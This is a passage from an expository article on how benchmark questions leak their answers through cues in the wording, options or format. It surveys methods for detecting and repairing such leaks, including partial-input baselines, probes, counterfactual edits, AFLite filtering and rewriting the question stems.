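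The same extra training raised VST-7B's counting score on VSI-Bench from 36.8% to 72.0%. On the rebuilt benchmark, which has a more even spread of counts, it lowered the score from 36.9% to 35.4%. The rebuilding also corrected many wrong answers, so removing the patterns may not account for the whole difference.

### Removing the most predictable questions

Since every question has a bias score, a designer can remove the questions with the highest scores. Brown and colleagues do this in batches, a procedure they call *Iterative Bias Pruning*. After each batch, they repeat the stress-test on the remaining questions, stopping when they have removed a set number or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. Repeating the test matters because each removal changes the patterns. If a designer deletes most of the questions whose answer is 2, for instance, 3 may become the best guess.

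They made the released set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using separate filters they wrote by hand for each type of question, rather than this automated procedure. The filters relied on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

For the LLaVA-Video model with the extra training, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0. Some drop was inevitable, because the filters targeted questions that a model could answer without the video. The score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Brown and colleagues also deleted the same number of questions at random, to check whether the change came only from having fewer questions.

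| Questions removed | Questions left | Gap between scores with and without video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,130 | 12.4 |
| Random | About 2,360 | 12.2–12.4 |
| Automated pruning within each question type | About 2,360 | 14.1–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 |

Choosing the questions carefully therefore made a difference, and the hand-written filters did better than the automated procedure. A milder version of the automated procedure, which removed 19.5% of the questions without balancing the types, left the gap at 12.4.

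The benefit depended on the model. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, another model built for spatial reasoning. Among five models that scored lower without video, it grew by at most 2.2 points for four and shrank slightly for the fifth. This makes sense if those models hadn't learned the patterns. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions with the largest gains widened one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that removing 100 questions at random produced.

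Removing 54% of the questions makes the margins of error almost 50% wider. It also changes the mix of questions, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore advise against treating the smaller set as a replacement for VSI-Bench.

Other researchers already use the filtered set as a check. *SpatialDuet* (2026) describes it as the questions that a text-only model can't answer from non-visual patterns. That is too strong, because training on similar questions still raised LLaVA-Video's score on the filtered set by 11.7 points when the model was tested without video. *ReTAC* (2026) more accurately describes the filtering as a way to reduce the number of questions that can be answered from such patterns. Brown and colleagues didn't repeat the stress-test on the filtered set, so nobody knows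 how many patterns remain or whether the filtering created new ones.

### Questions that are supposed to have no answer

Some benchmarks test whether a model will decline to answer when the image doesn't contain the information needed. They mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and a cue is anything that lets a model tell the two apart without using both the question and the image.

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) looked for such cues in three existing benchmarks. They gave a vision-language model each question and its options without the image, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have answered. They trained a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from these states whether the question was answerable, again holding out one fold at a time. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

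| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions | AUC from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | Correct option missing | 1.000 |
| MM-UPD | Options from another question | 0.998 |
| MM-UPD | Image doesn't match the question | 0.500 |
| TUBench | About photographs | 0.849 |
| TUBench | About geometry | 0.843 |
| TUBench | About program code | 0.587 |
| TUBench | About tables with blanked-out cells | 0.500 |
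| UNK-VQA | Several kinds | 0.509 |

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), which introduced MM-UPD, describes how the benchmark's designers made these questions, and their method explains much of the pattern. In one part, they deleted the correct option. A model should need the image to notice that no remaining option is right, but the deletion can leave a trace in the text, such as a shorter list. In another part, they replaced each question's options with those from a different question. The high AUC there is less of a fault, because the mismatch is clear from the text alone, as when a question about color comes with a list of cities. In the last part, they changed only the image, so the text contains no clue.

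The tables in TUBench show that a cue can also be in the image instead of the text. Blanking out a cell leaves the question unchanged, so the text-only probe could only guess. A probe given only the image was right 99.7% of the time, presumably because it could detect the blank cells without knowing whether the question needed them.

The text-only probe saw both the stem and the options, so its results don't show which of the two gives the answer away. A low AUC can also mean that the probe is weak. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) used a different model and trained probes on 7,000 questions from UNK-VQA. On 2,000 other questions, they got an AUC of 0.51 from the question alone, but none of their methods, including those that used the image, did better than 0.54. If the probes couldn't detect missing evidence even with the image, their failure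 on the text is weak evidence that the text contains no cues.

He and Chen also built their own benchmark, VAD-R, and used a text-only probe to filter it. From 30,386 candidate questions, they kept the 8,357 whose answerability was hardest to predict from the text. Further checks and balancing reduced these to 1,852. On the 300 test questions, a new text-only probe had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. But both probes used the internal states of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the filter had already removed the cues that were easiest to find with that model. A probe of another model might find different ones. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B in their stress-test, only 60% of the 1,000 most suspect questions remained in the top 1,000.

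## How can one tell whether a model follows a cue or knows the answer?

Suppose the people who wrote yes-or-no questions about photographs tended to add "actually" when the answer was no, as in "Is there actually a dog in this picture?" A model trained on similar questions might score well without the photographs, but a model that has the photograph may use it and ignore "actually". *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for the mistake in a record of an AI agent's work, points out that success with part of the input shows that a cue exists but not that models use it.

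Researchers therefore have to find out why a model succeeds when something is missing, and then whether it does the same when nothing is.

### Why a model can succeed without the evidence

A model that answers correctly without the image or passage may have used a cue. It may also have relied on knowledge of the subject, had the question in its training data, or inferred what the missing part contained. Each explanation would lead to different results in further tests.

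| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cue in the wording | The model switches to a wrong option when an edit makes the cue point there |
| General knowledge | The model also succeeds on new questions by other writers, and people who know the subject can answer without the evidence too |
| Memorized question | The model does much worse on fresh questions of the same kind |
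| Inference of the missing part | The model can write down the missing question, and its version leads to the key more often than an unrelated one |

These tests are less conclusive than they appear in the table. Success on other writers' questions is weak evidence of knowledge if the writers share habits. For instance, the classifier that Proebsting and Poliak trained on human-written sentences did even better on sentences written by GPT-4. A model may also succeed for different reasons on different questions.

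Fresh questions rule out memorization but can contain new cues. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when models look things up, includes 200 questions that can be answered only from news articles from November 2025, so a model trained before then can't have memorized the answers. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, and the researchers had to ask it to make the distractors as long as the key because mismatches were common. Explicit references to time also appeared in 117 of the news stems, but in only one of the stems of the 200 comparison questions, which didn't depend on the articles. A model that ran a search whenever it saw a date could therefore seem to recognize which questions it couldn't answer from memory.

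Balepur and colleagues tested whether models infer the missing question by giving them the options with either the question they had guessed or a random one from the same benchmark. Models did worse with the random question in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so their guesses contained useful information. But guessing the question doesn't fully explain their success, because the items they answered correctly straight from the options only partly overlapped with those they answered correctly through a guessed question (average kappa 0.32). Guesses that didn't match the original question also helped little. In a sample of such guesses from Llama 2, all with an answer among the options, a person with access to Google would have chosen the original question's correct answer 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

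A model's written reasoning can suggest whether it followed a cue or knew the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* reports three checks of this reasoning. Models kept their original answers far more often than chance when they had to reason first, GPT-5 predicted the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning revealed cues the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. The study treats the reasoning only as "soft evidence". That caution is sensible, because Wang and colleagues found models whose explanations mentioned a patient's personal details even though removing those details barely changed the models' answers.

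### When the blind test finds nothing

If a model scores no better than chance without the evidence, it is tempting to conclude that the benchmark has no cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that this doesn't follow. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, choosing them so that the pair gives away the label:

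| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer. A model given both code words can look up the label without understanding either sentence. The example is artificial, but hiding either the stem or the options would also hide the cue in the *Hard Times* question.

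Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the original SNLI. They trained a BERT classifier on each hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy was 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the extra noun and 88.3% with both full sentences. The 4.5-point gain from the noun equals 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's errors.

In one of these questions, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". Adding the noun changed the classifier's answer from entailment to contradiction, which was correct, probably because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. Feng and colleagues call the noun useless to a human reader, which is debatable, since most people know that children smile for photographs. Still, the classifier answered correctly without learning what the premise said about this boy.

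If a model scores at chance when it gets the text without the evidence, that rules out only the cues this model could find in the text. To look for cues that combine the text with the evidence, a researcher can restore a small piece of evidence that shouldn't be enough to answer the question, such as one noun or a heavily blurred image, and see whether accuracy rises.

### When a model could ignore the evidence but doesn't

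A model trained on questions full of cues does not necessarily rely on them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares training such a model to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A person who sees only part of each example has to cheat, but a person who sees the complete examples may still learn to do the task properly.

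Researchers trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses alone and another on the full sentence pairs. The first scored 70% and the second 91%. They then chose test questions that were likely to contain cues, because either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered them correctly. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was.

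In one hypothesis, a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This was false under the original premise, which placed her in a lush green field, but became true when the premise was changed to place her in the middle of the Sahara. Any cue in the hypothesis still points to "contradiction", so a model that follows it will now be wrong. The table shows the full model's accuracy on the edited questions, 50 per row.

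| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa averaged 73%. A model that relied entirely on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old labels and got very few right, and the word-counting model scored only 16%. RoBERTa must usually have been using the premise, even though its training data often allowed it to answer without doing so. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success without the evidence is only a warning that the full model might be ignoring it.

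The third row is an exception to their summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. Neutral hypotheses often add a detail or a purpose, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such details as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. These edited questions may also just be harder. The same uncertainty applies to the drop from 91% to 73%, because the researchers didn't make similar edits to questions without cues for comparison.

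That result also comes from one small model, tested on sentence pairs from SNLI and a dataset derived from it. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) covered ten datasets, including reading comprehension and questions about images. They replaced the premise, passage or image with one from another question chosen at random. They checked 50 questions per dataset by hand, and the swap made the original answer wrong for 92% to 100% of them. They then measured how often a model changed its answer after the swap.

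Whether models relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and strong cues in the data didn't always lead models to rely on them. When the premise was replaced with a random one, GPT-3 changed its answer less often if its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that a model is reading more carefully. The replacement test is also easy to pass, because a random premise is usually about a different subject and a model can simply notice that the two texts don't belong together.

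### Changing the cue and watching the answer

Pacchiardi and colleagues' comparison left open whether a model follows a cue or just finds the questions that contain it easier. Researchers can find out which by running experiments with edited questions.

The simplest edit is to delete the cue. This works well for a word like "actually", which can be removed without changing what the question asks. Deleting a whole premise or image works badly because it leaves an input unlike those the model learned from. Elazar and colleagues point out that the model may then react to the strangeness of the input, and its response may reveal little about what it normally does.

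Reversing the cue is a harsher test than deleting it. A model that depended on the cue can still guess after a deletion, but a reversed cue leads it to the wrong answer, so its accuracy can fall below chance. Srikanth and Rudinger reverse the cue by editing premises, and Niven and Kao do so by mirroring arguments.

A researcher can also move a cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, the AI judge reads the same record twice, with one cue in a different place each time and the real mistake unmoved. If the judge changes its answer, the cue must be responsible. The study also measures accuracy, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it. For example, it might find the mistake only when the cue is in its usual place. The equivalent for exam questions is to swap a suspect phrase between a question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no.

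Rewording the whole stem can show that a model relies on cues nobody has identified. But the new wording may change the meaning or add a new cue, so people need to check it, as Lu and colleagues did with their math problems.

When researchers can't edit the questions, they can compare existing ones with and without the cue, after matching them for difficulty. They could match on how many people answer each question correctly when given the evidence, or on the accuracy of models that never had a chance to learn the cue. This is the weakest design because the two sets of questions may still differ in other ways.

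It also helps to compare a model, question by question, with a rule that uses only the cue. Suppose the rule scores 70% and the model scores 75%. The model may be right wherever the rule is right, plus on another 5% of the questions. Or it may get 20% right that the rule gets wrong, and miss 15% that the rule gets right. We would expect the first result from a model that follows the cue and has a little skill besides. The second suggests that the model mostly relies on something other than the cue. Those 15% would not show up if we looked only at the questions the rule gets wrong.

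#### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 400 questions about photographs, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no", and none contains "actually". The researcher writes two more versions of each question, one that adds "actually" and one that adds "shown", as in "Is there a dog shown in this picture?" The version with "shown" is a control, since adding any word might affect the model.

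| Version | "No" answers when "yes" is correct | "No" answers when "no" is correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 82.5% |
| With "shown" | 32 of 200 | 161 of 200 | 82.3% |
| With "actually" | 54 of 200 | 176 of 200 | 80.5% |

Adding "actually" produces 40 more "no" answers, while adding "shown" produces only three more. The model therefore treats "actually" as a sign of "no". Overall accuracy hardly changes, because about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

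The researcher can then estimate how much the cue is worth on the original benchmark. Suppose "actually" appears there in 90% of the questions whose answer is "no" and 10% of those whose answer is "yes":

Accuracy on "no" questions = 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 80% = 87.2%

Accuracy on "yes" questions = 0.1 × 73% + 0.9 × 85% = 83.8%

The average is 85.5%, three points above the accuracy on plain questions. So the model follows the cue, but the cue accounts for little of its score. The rest may come from the photographs or from some other cue, since the experiment tests only one word. Repeating the experiment without the photographs would show whether the model then relies more on "actually".

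### Medical questions about an imaginary organ

It is hard to rule out general knowledge when the questions are about real subjects. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to do so by inventing an organ called the Glianorex. They built the test in four steps:

1. A physician wrote a short account of the organ's anatomy, hormones and diseases.
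2. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words.
3. Each model wrote four-option questions from sections of its own textbook, for a total of 488.
4. The same models translated the textbooks and questions into French.

The researchers then gave 14 models the questions without the textbooks, and the models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians, who hadn't seen the textbooks either, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what they would get by guessing.

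In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the complete questions and 46.5% on the options alone, so the options alone accounted for almost half of its advantage over guessing. Its written reasoning included invented facts about the Glianorex, rules borrowed from real diseases, and exam tactics such as preferring a specific answer to generic ones. The options it chose weren't significantly longer than the others, so length doesn't explain its success.

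Griot and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognizing patterns and applying test-taking strategies, and that multiple-choice benchmarks may overstate their medical ability. They also found that models that scored higher on real medical exam questions tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, and suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition. But better general reasoning would also raise scores on both.

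A model can sometimes answer a question about an invented organ by using general medical knowledge rather than exam tactics. One of the published questions about the Glianorex describes a 45-year-old man with mood swings and tremors. He works nights, gets little exercise, drinks alcohol and eats processed food low in micronutrients. Only the correct option addresses all of these habits, with a nutritional supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol and a strategy for his body clock. A solver can find it by matching the treatments to the problems, which takes ordinary knowledge about health and none about the Glianorex.

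The physicians had that knowledge too, and far more of it, yet they scored low. They reported guessing because the questions relied heavily on fictional terms. Two people who saw no point in looking for hints may not show how well physicians could do. It would be fairer to pay people for each correct answer.

#### Did the way the questions were made help the models?

Language models wrote these questions, so another language model may have found the keys because they resembled the correct answers a language model would write. This has some support, since Zotos and colleagues found that distractors from different language models resembled one another and were generally unlike those written by people.

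Griot and colleagues had two models write questions, partly to guard against this problem. Averaging their published English results gives 67% on GPT-4 Turbo's questions and 64% on Claude's, and GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on its own questions (65%) than on Claude's (69%). Models evidently don't need to recognize their own writing to score well, but the two writers may still share habits. Griot and colleagues also argue that such habits are unlikely to explain the whole gap because the physicians scored so low, but this isn't convincing, since a language model may pick up on patterns that a physician would miss.

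Another study with invented facts shows how a model's familiarity with style can look like knowledge. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other documents about fictional events, along with questions about them. They discarded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the documents. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two thirds of the events, its multiple-choice accuracy rose on questions about those events, and almost as much on questions about the remaining events, which it had never read about.

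Training on ordinary web text alone produced no such improvement, so something in the fictional documents must have helped. The model may have learned what GPT-4o's invented facts tend to be like. The documents may also have overlapped more than Kirchenbauer and colleagues intended, and they say they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style.

However, machine-written questions don't always give away their answers. *SciCustom* (2026) describes a system for generating science questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22% on 500 of these questions, close to random guessing, when it was given the options and a simplified question but not the scientific context. The simplification may have removed cues along with the context, so this is a weaker test than giving the model the original wording.

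The Glianorex results therefore show that models can do well on machine-written questions without knowing the facts being tested, but not that they can do equally well this way on exams written by people. To find out how much the question writer matters, physicians could write a second set of questions from the same textbooks. If models' scores fell to near 25%, the machine-written wording would be the likely cause of their higher scores on the original set. As another check, Griot and colleagues suggest writing questions about real clinical findings published after the models' training.

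### Questions made of random words

A model can also score well because of a pattern unrelated to wording. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, demonstrate this with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 meaningless questions. Each stem is five to twenty random words, each of the four options is one to six random words, and the researchers chose the correct option at random. No knowledge or skill could help, so a model should score 25%.

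The researchers tested 13 models with downloadable weights, putting five worked examples before each question. Several models had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. The arrangement of the answers explains these scores. In each run, the researchers moved the correct answer to one position, such as B, in both the examples and the test questions, so a model could choose B because the answer to every example was B.

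A model that scores above 95% in most runs must be copying the pattern in the examples, because a fixed preference for one letter couldn't produce that score. A model that always chose A would score 100% when the correct answer was A and 0% when it was B, C or D, for an average of 25%. The reasoning of some models, such as GPT-OSS, explicitly mentioned the examples' answers. Other models, such as Qwen3-8B, didn't mention them but still consistently scored above 50%.

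The result shows how strongly a few examples can influence a model's answer. It doesn't mean that models get 95% on real tests by copying examples, because copying is a reasonable response to a meaningless question, and ordinary benchmarks rarely put every correct answer in the same position.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked the models to write out the full text of their chosen option. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. The plain-language summary of *ABCD* reports that most models that had scored 95% fell to roughly 25%, though the study itself found that some models still had medians of about 50%. Those medians may have stayed higher because dashes don't hide an option's place in the list, so a model can still copy "the second one".

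In a blind or choices-only test, a model that copies the pattern of answers in the examples could easily appear to be following a cue in the wording. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the options separately for every example and question. They can also replace all the words with random ones while keeping the same letters, answer positions and examples. Any score still above chance must come from the format.

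## How are leaking questions repaired, and does the repair work?

Benchmark designers have four main ways to repair questions that give away their answers.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete questions | Remove those that a model answers too easily or without the evidence | Loses some sound questions |
| Rewrite questions | Edit the cue out of the stem or options | Can add new faults, so people have to check the edits |
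| Pair questions | Use the same wording twice, with different correct answers | Needs a second image or passage for every question |
| Drop the options | Let the model answer in its own words | Many questions make no sense without their options |

The best evidence that a repair worked is a lower score from a model that played no part in the repair and sees only the text. A drop in ordinary scores is weaker evidence, because deleting any large set of questions that models get right will lower those scores.

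### AFLite and WinoGrande

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential deletion method called AFLite. Its benchmark consists of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so ____ has less time to get ready for school. Online workers wrote the sentences in pairs, called *twins*, in which changing a word such as "less" to "more" changes the answer. Other workers rejected sentences solvable by simple word association.

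That left about 53,000 questions, which AFLite filtered as follows:

1. Set aside 6,000 questions, use them to train the language model RoBERTa, and then discard them.
2. Use RoBERTa to convert each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding.
3. Train 64 logistic regression classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these embeddings, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
4. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were correct.
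5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 75%.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, about 14 of the 64 classifiers train on any given question, and the other 50 or so predict its answer. If 40 of those 50 are right, the question scores 80% and is a candidate for deletion. The process left 12,282 questions.

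To check the result, the researchers measured how much the distribution of embeddings differed between the two possible answers, with 0 meaning no difference. AFLite reduced the figure from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting questions at random reduced it only to 2.51, and a filter based on individual words to 2.42. But AFLite used these same embeddings to choose what to delete, so the low figure doesn't show that the remaining questions are free of cues other models could use.

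The best system at the time scored 79.1% on the filtered benchmark, compared with 94.0% for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a later system reached 91.2%, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If that judgment is right, systems could still score well on the filtered benchmark by means other than the commonsense reasoning it was meant to test.

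AFLite also can't distinguish a cue from an easy question, because its classifiers use embeddings of the whole question. One question it deleted involves a monkey that loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a cue because a solver can match the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loves, but a person might reason in much the same way.

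*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied AFLite to other datasets, and the best scores fell by 30 points on SNLI and 20 on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Models trained on the filtered data also did better on separate tests designed to be difficult. This suggests that the filter removed some misleading patterns from the training data, which the fall in scores alone could not show.

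### Deleting questions that models answer blind

A designer can avoid some of this ambiguity by hiding the evidence from the model that does the filtering. If the model still answers a question correctly, the question may not test the use of that evidence. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *MMMU-Pro* for MMMU, the set of university questions with images. Four language models each tried every question ten times without the image, and had to give an answer even if they first responded that the image was missing. The researchers deleted a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times.

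One MMMU question asks which group gave the most support to the Grange, represented by a figure in a cartoon. Llama 3 70B answered it correctly without the image. A model that knows the Grange was an American farmers' organization can choose "Western farmers" from the text alone.

The repeated attempts protect sound questions from being deleted because of lucky guesses. A model guessing afresh each time among four options would get more than five of ten right only about 2% of the time. But models often repeat the same answer. If each of the four models always chose the same arbitrary option, three or more would be right on about 5% of questions, which is still a modest loss.

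Other filters are less careful. *DataVista* (2026), a video benchmark, has Gemini 3 Flash answer each question once from the text alone and discards the ones the model gets right. People review only the rest. A model guessing on four-option questions would be right 25% of the time, so this rule could delete a quarter of those that truly require the video. *MMBench* (2023) uses three language models to flag questions, but people check the flagged questions before deleting any. This takes more work but saves sound questions that the models got right by luck.

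After filtering, Yue and colleagues increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote new distractors, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people reviewed the results twice. Reviewers also removed questions with little connection to their image, leaving 1,730.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation questions, 64.7% on the filtered questions with the original options, and 54.0% with the extra options. Part of the second drop comes from the chance level falling from 24.9% to 12.8%. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it must have known 53.0% to score 64.7%. With the extra options it should then have scored 53.0 + 47.0 × 0.128, or about 59.0%. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain about 5.7 of the 10.7 points. The rest could come from weaker cues or more tempting distractors, but also from new distractors that are arguably correct.

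### A test of dangerous biology

A filter can also hide the stem to find questions whose options give away the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this kind of filter on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The paper studies whether removing dangerous material from training data keeps models from learning it.

The researchers gave three models the options without the stem. All three chose the key in 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If the models had guessed independently among four options, we would expect this in only about 20 questions. The researchers classified the 405 as shortcut questions and called the other 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. They report a substantial accuracy gap between the two groups, which they take as confirmation that the original test contains exploitable patterns.

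The gap may also arise because a model that knows biology can recognize the only true statement among the options, or work out what the question was. Some of the 405 questions may therefore be easy but still measure real knowledge, and deleting them could make a dangerous model look less knowledgeable than it is. Reporting both scores is safer than relying on the smaller set alone.

### When the filter is also a contestant

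Removing questions because one model answers them correctly can distort comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied AFLite to the test questions of four benchmarks, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%.

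The model rankings changed with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filter was built from the same base model as the one being ranked. We would expect this if a filter removes the questions its base model tends to get right and keeps the ones it tends to get wrong.

Phang and colleagues also checked how often the five people who had labeled each question agreed. Stronger filters left a larger share of questions on which the labelers disagreed, while the questions deleted in the first round had high agreement. Some of the surviving questions may be difficult but fair. Others may be ambiguous or have the wrong key, and a model can fail those for good reasons. Using several different models as filters might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but the researchers warn that it wouldn't solve the problem of ambiguous or wrongly keyed questions.

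A recent medical benchmark has a similar distortion. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSlide, a set of about 149,000 four-option questions on digital images of tissue slides. One subset of the test includes only questions that three general-purpose models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, got wrong when they voted on the answer without seeing the slide.

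| Model | Full test | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B (helped to filter) | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| WSI-LLaVA (did not) | 54.0% | 46.6% |

With access to the slides, both models scored almost the same on the full test but 20 points apart on the subset. WSI-LLaVA may have trained on some of the source material, but that would have helped it on the full test too. Without the slides, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 16.7% on the subset, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter had selected questions where its guesses from the text alone were wrong.

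Filters based on a benchmark's own statistics, such as the hand-written ones used to create VSI-Bench-Debiased, don't depend on one model's successes in this way, but their designers have to know which patterns to look for.

### What a filter leaves behind

As with MMStar, a filter that lowers the scores of prompted models can leave patterns that a model can learn through training. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, and models prompted with only the options do worse on it than on the original. But *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, did better on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%) after training on the options alone.

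The same check found that a repair of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, had limited success. Other researchers had shown that a solver could often pick the correct answer from a question's four options by choosing the odd one out. The designers then released a version with only two options per question, which rules out that trick. Qwen3-4B still scored 83% without seeing the questions, where guessing would score 50%.

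On MMMU-Pro, the model scored 51% from the options alone, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten options. The 51% may be too high. The benchmark includes every question twice, as ordinary text and as a picture of that text, and the researchers combined the two versions before splitting the data into training and test sets. Unless they kept both versions of each question together, the model could have memorized some options in training that reappeared in the test.

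### Rewriting the stem

Rewriting keeps questions that a filter would delete. For CleanSlide, Zhang and colleagues took questions from existing benchmarks and had the language model Qwen3-32B write others from pathology reports. A program then searched the stems for four kinds of suspicious language:

- names of molecular markers or laboratory stains
- words for a tumor's stage or grade
- phrases that announce a finding, such as "consistent with"
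- phrases that state the diagnosis

The program also flagged any stem that shared two or more content words (words that carry most of the meaning, unlike "the" or "of") with the key. This rule would catch the school question described earlier, in which only the key repeated "extended time" and "504 plan". Because it compares the stem only with the key, it would also flag harmless questions in which every option repeats the same two words from the stem.

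Qwen3-32B rewrote 12,534 of the flagged stems, with instructions to leave the options and key alone. One original stem asked for the grade of a lung tumor "showing moderate differentiation and signs of keratinization". Moderate differentiation is the definition of grade 2, so the stem gave away the correct answer, "G2". The new stem asks only for the grade of the tumor in the slide. The list of grade words caught this leak, which the word-overlap rule would have missed because "G2" shares no words with the stem.

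It is unclear whether rewriting the stems lowered text-only accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B scored 41% on the finished benchmark, CleanSlide, without the slides, but they give no comparable score for the same questions before the rewriting. The same model had text-only scores of 67% and 52% on two of the source benchmarks, WSI-Bench and SlideBench. The rewriting may explain little or much of the difference, because CleanSlide also contains many new questions, and the researchers had shortened options and removed duplicates.

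Other evidence suggests that few obvious leaks remain. The automatic check flags 8.5% of CleanSlide's stems, compared with 28% of WSI-Bench's. Pathologists reviewed a sample of questions from older benchmarks and found none whose stem gave away the answer. They estimated that 98.1% didn't contain even a partial hint. But they found other problems, and would have kept only about 79% of these questions. Some were about treatment or molecular type, which a doctor can't determine from the tissue image alone. Editing the stem can't repair such a question, and removing its clinical details could make it worse.

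Zhang and colleagues kept the questions that the model could answer without seeing the slide, because pathologists also use background knowledge about which findings are common. They report scores with and without the slide. This is reasonable for measuring medical skill, as long as nobody quotes the score with the slide as a measure of image reading.

### Rewriting until the cue reverses

For CleanSlide, Qwen3-32B also shortened the options in 25,496 questions whose key was the longest. Cues in the structure of the options still affect 25.0% of questions by CleanSlide's measure, which flags a key that is longer than every distractor. That is about the rate expected for four-option questions if length were unrelated to correctness, so a repair that pushed it much lower would overshoot.

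Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026), in *MS-Exam-Gen*, set much stricter limits. Their system uses GPT-5 mini to write questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis from published guidelines. The questions test written knowledge and include no scans. An audit of an early pool of difficult questions flagged 1,217 of 1,293 as weak or likely to give away the answer, so the researchers replaced the pool and applied these limits to the new questions:

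| Requirement | Hard questions | Questions combining several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum stem length | 18 words | 35 words |
| Length of each option | 8–60 words | 14–70 words |
| Maximum extra length of the key | 4 words | 2 words |
| Maximum ratio of key length to distractor length | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Key may be the single longest option | Yes, within the limits above | No |

They then trained a logistic regression classifier to find the key without any medical knowledge. One version used only structural features of the options, such as length. The other also measured how many words each option shared with the stem, giving more weight to distinctive words. They tested each classifier on topics it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't succeed by learning the vocabulary of one topic. This *residual-cue classifier* checks whether a repair has left usable cues, and it takes little compute to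 run.

| Measure | Old difficult questions | New difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Key found from option structure | 65.7% | 36.4% |
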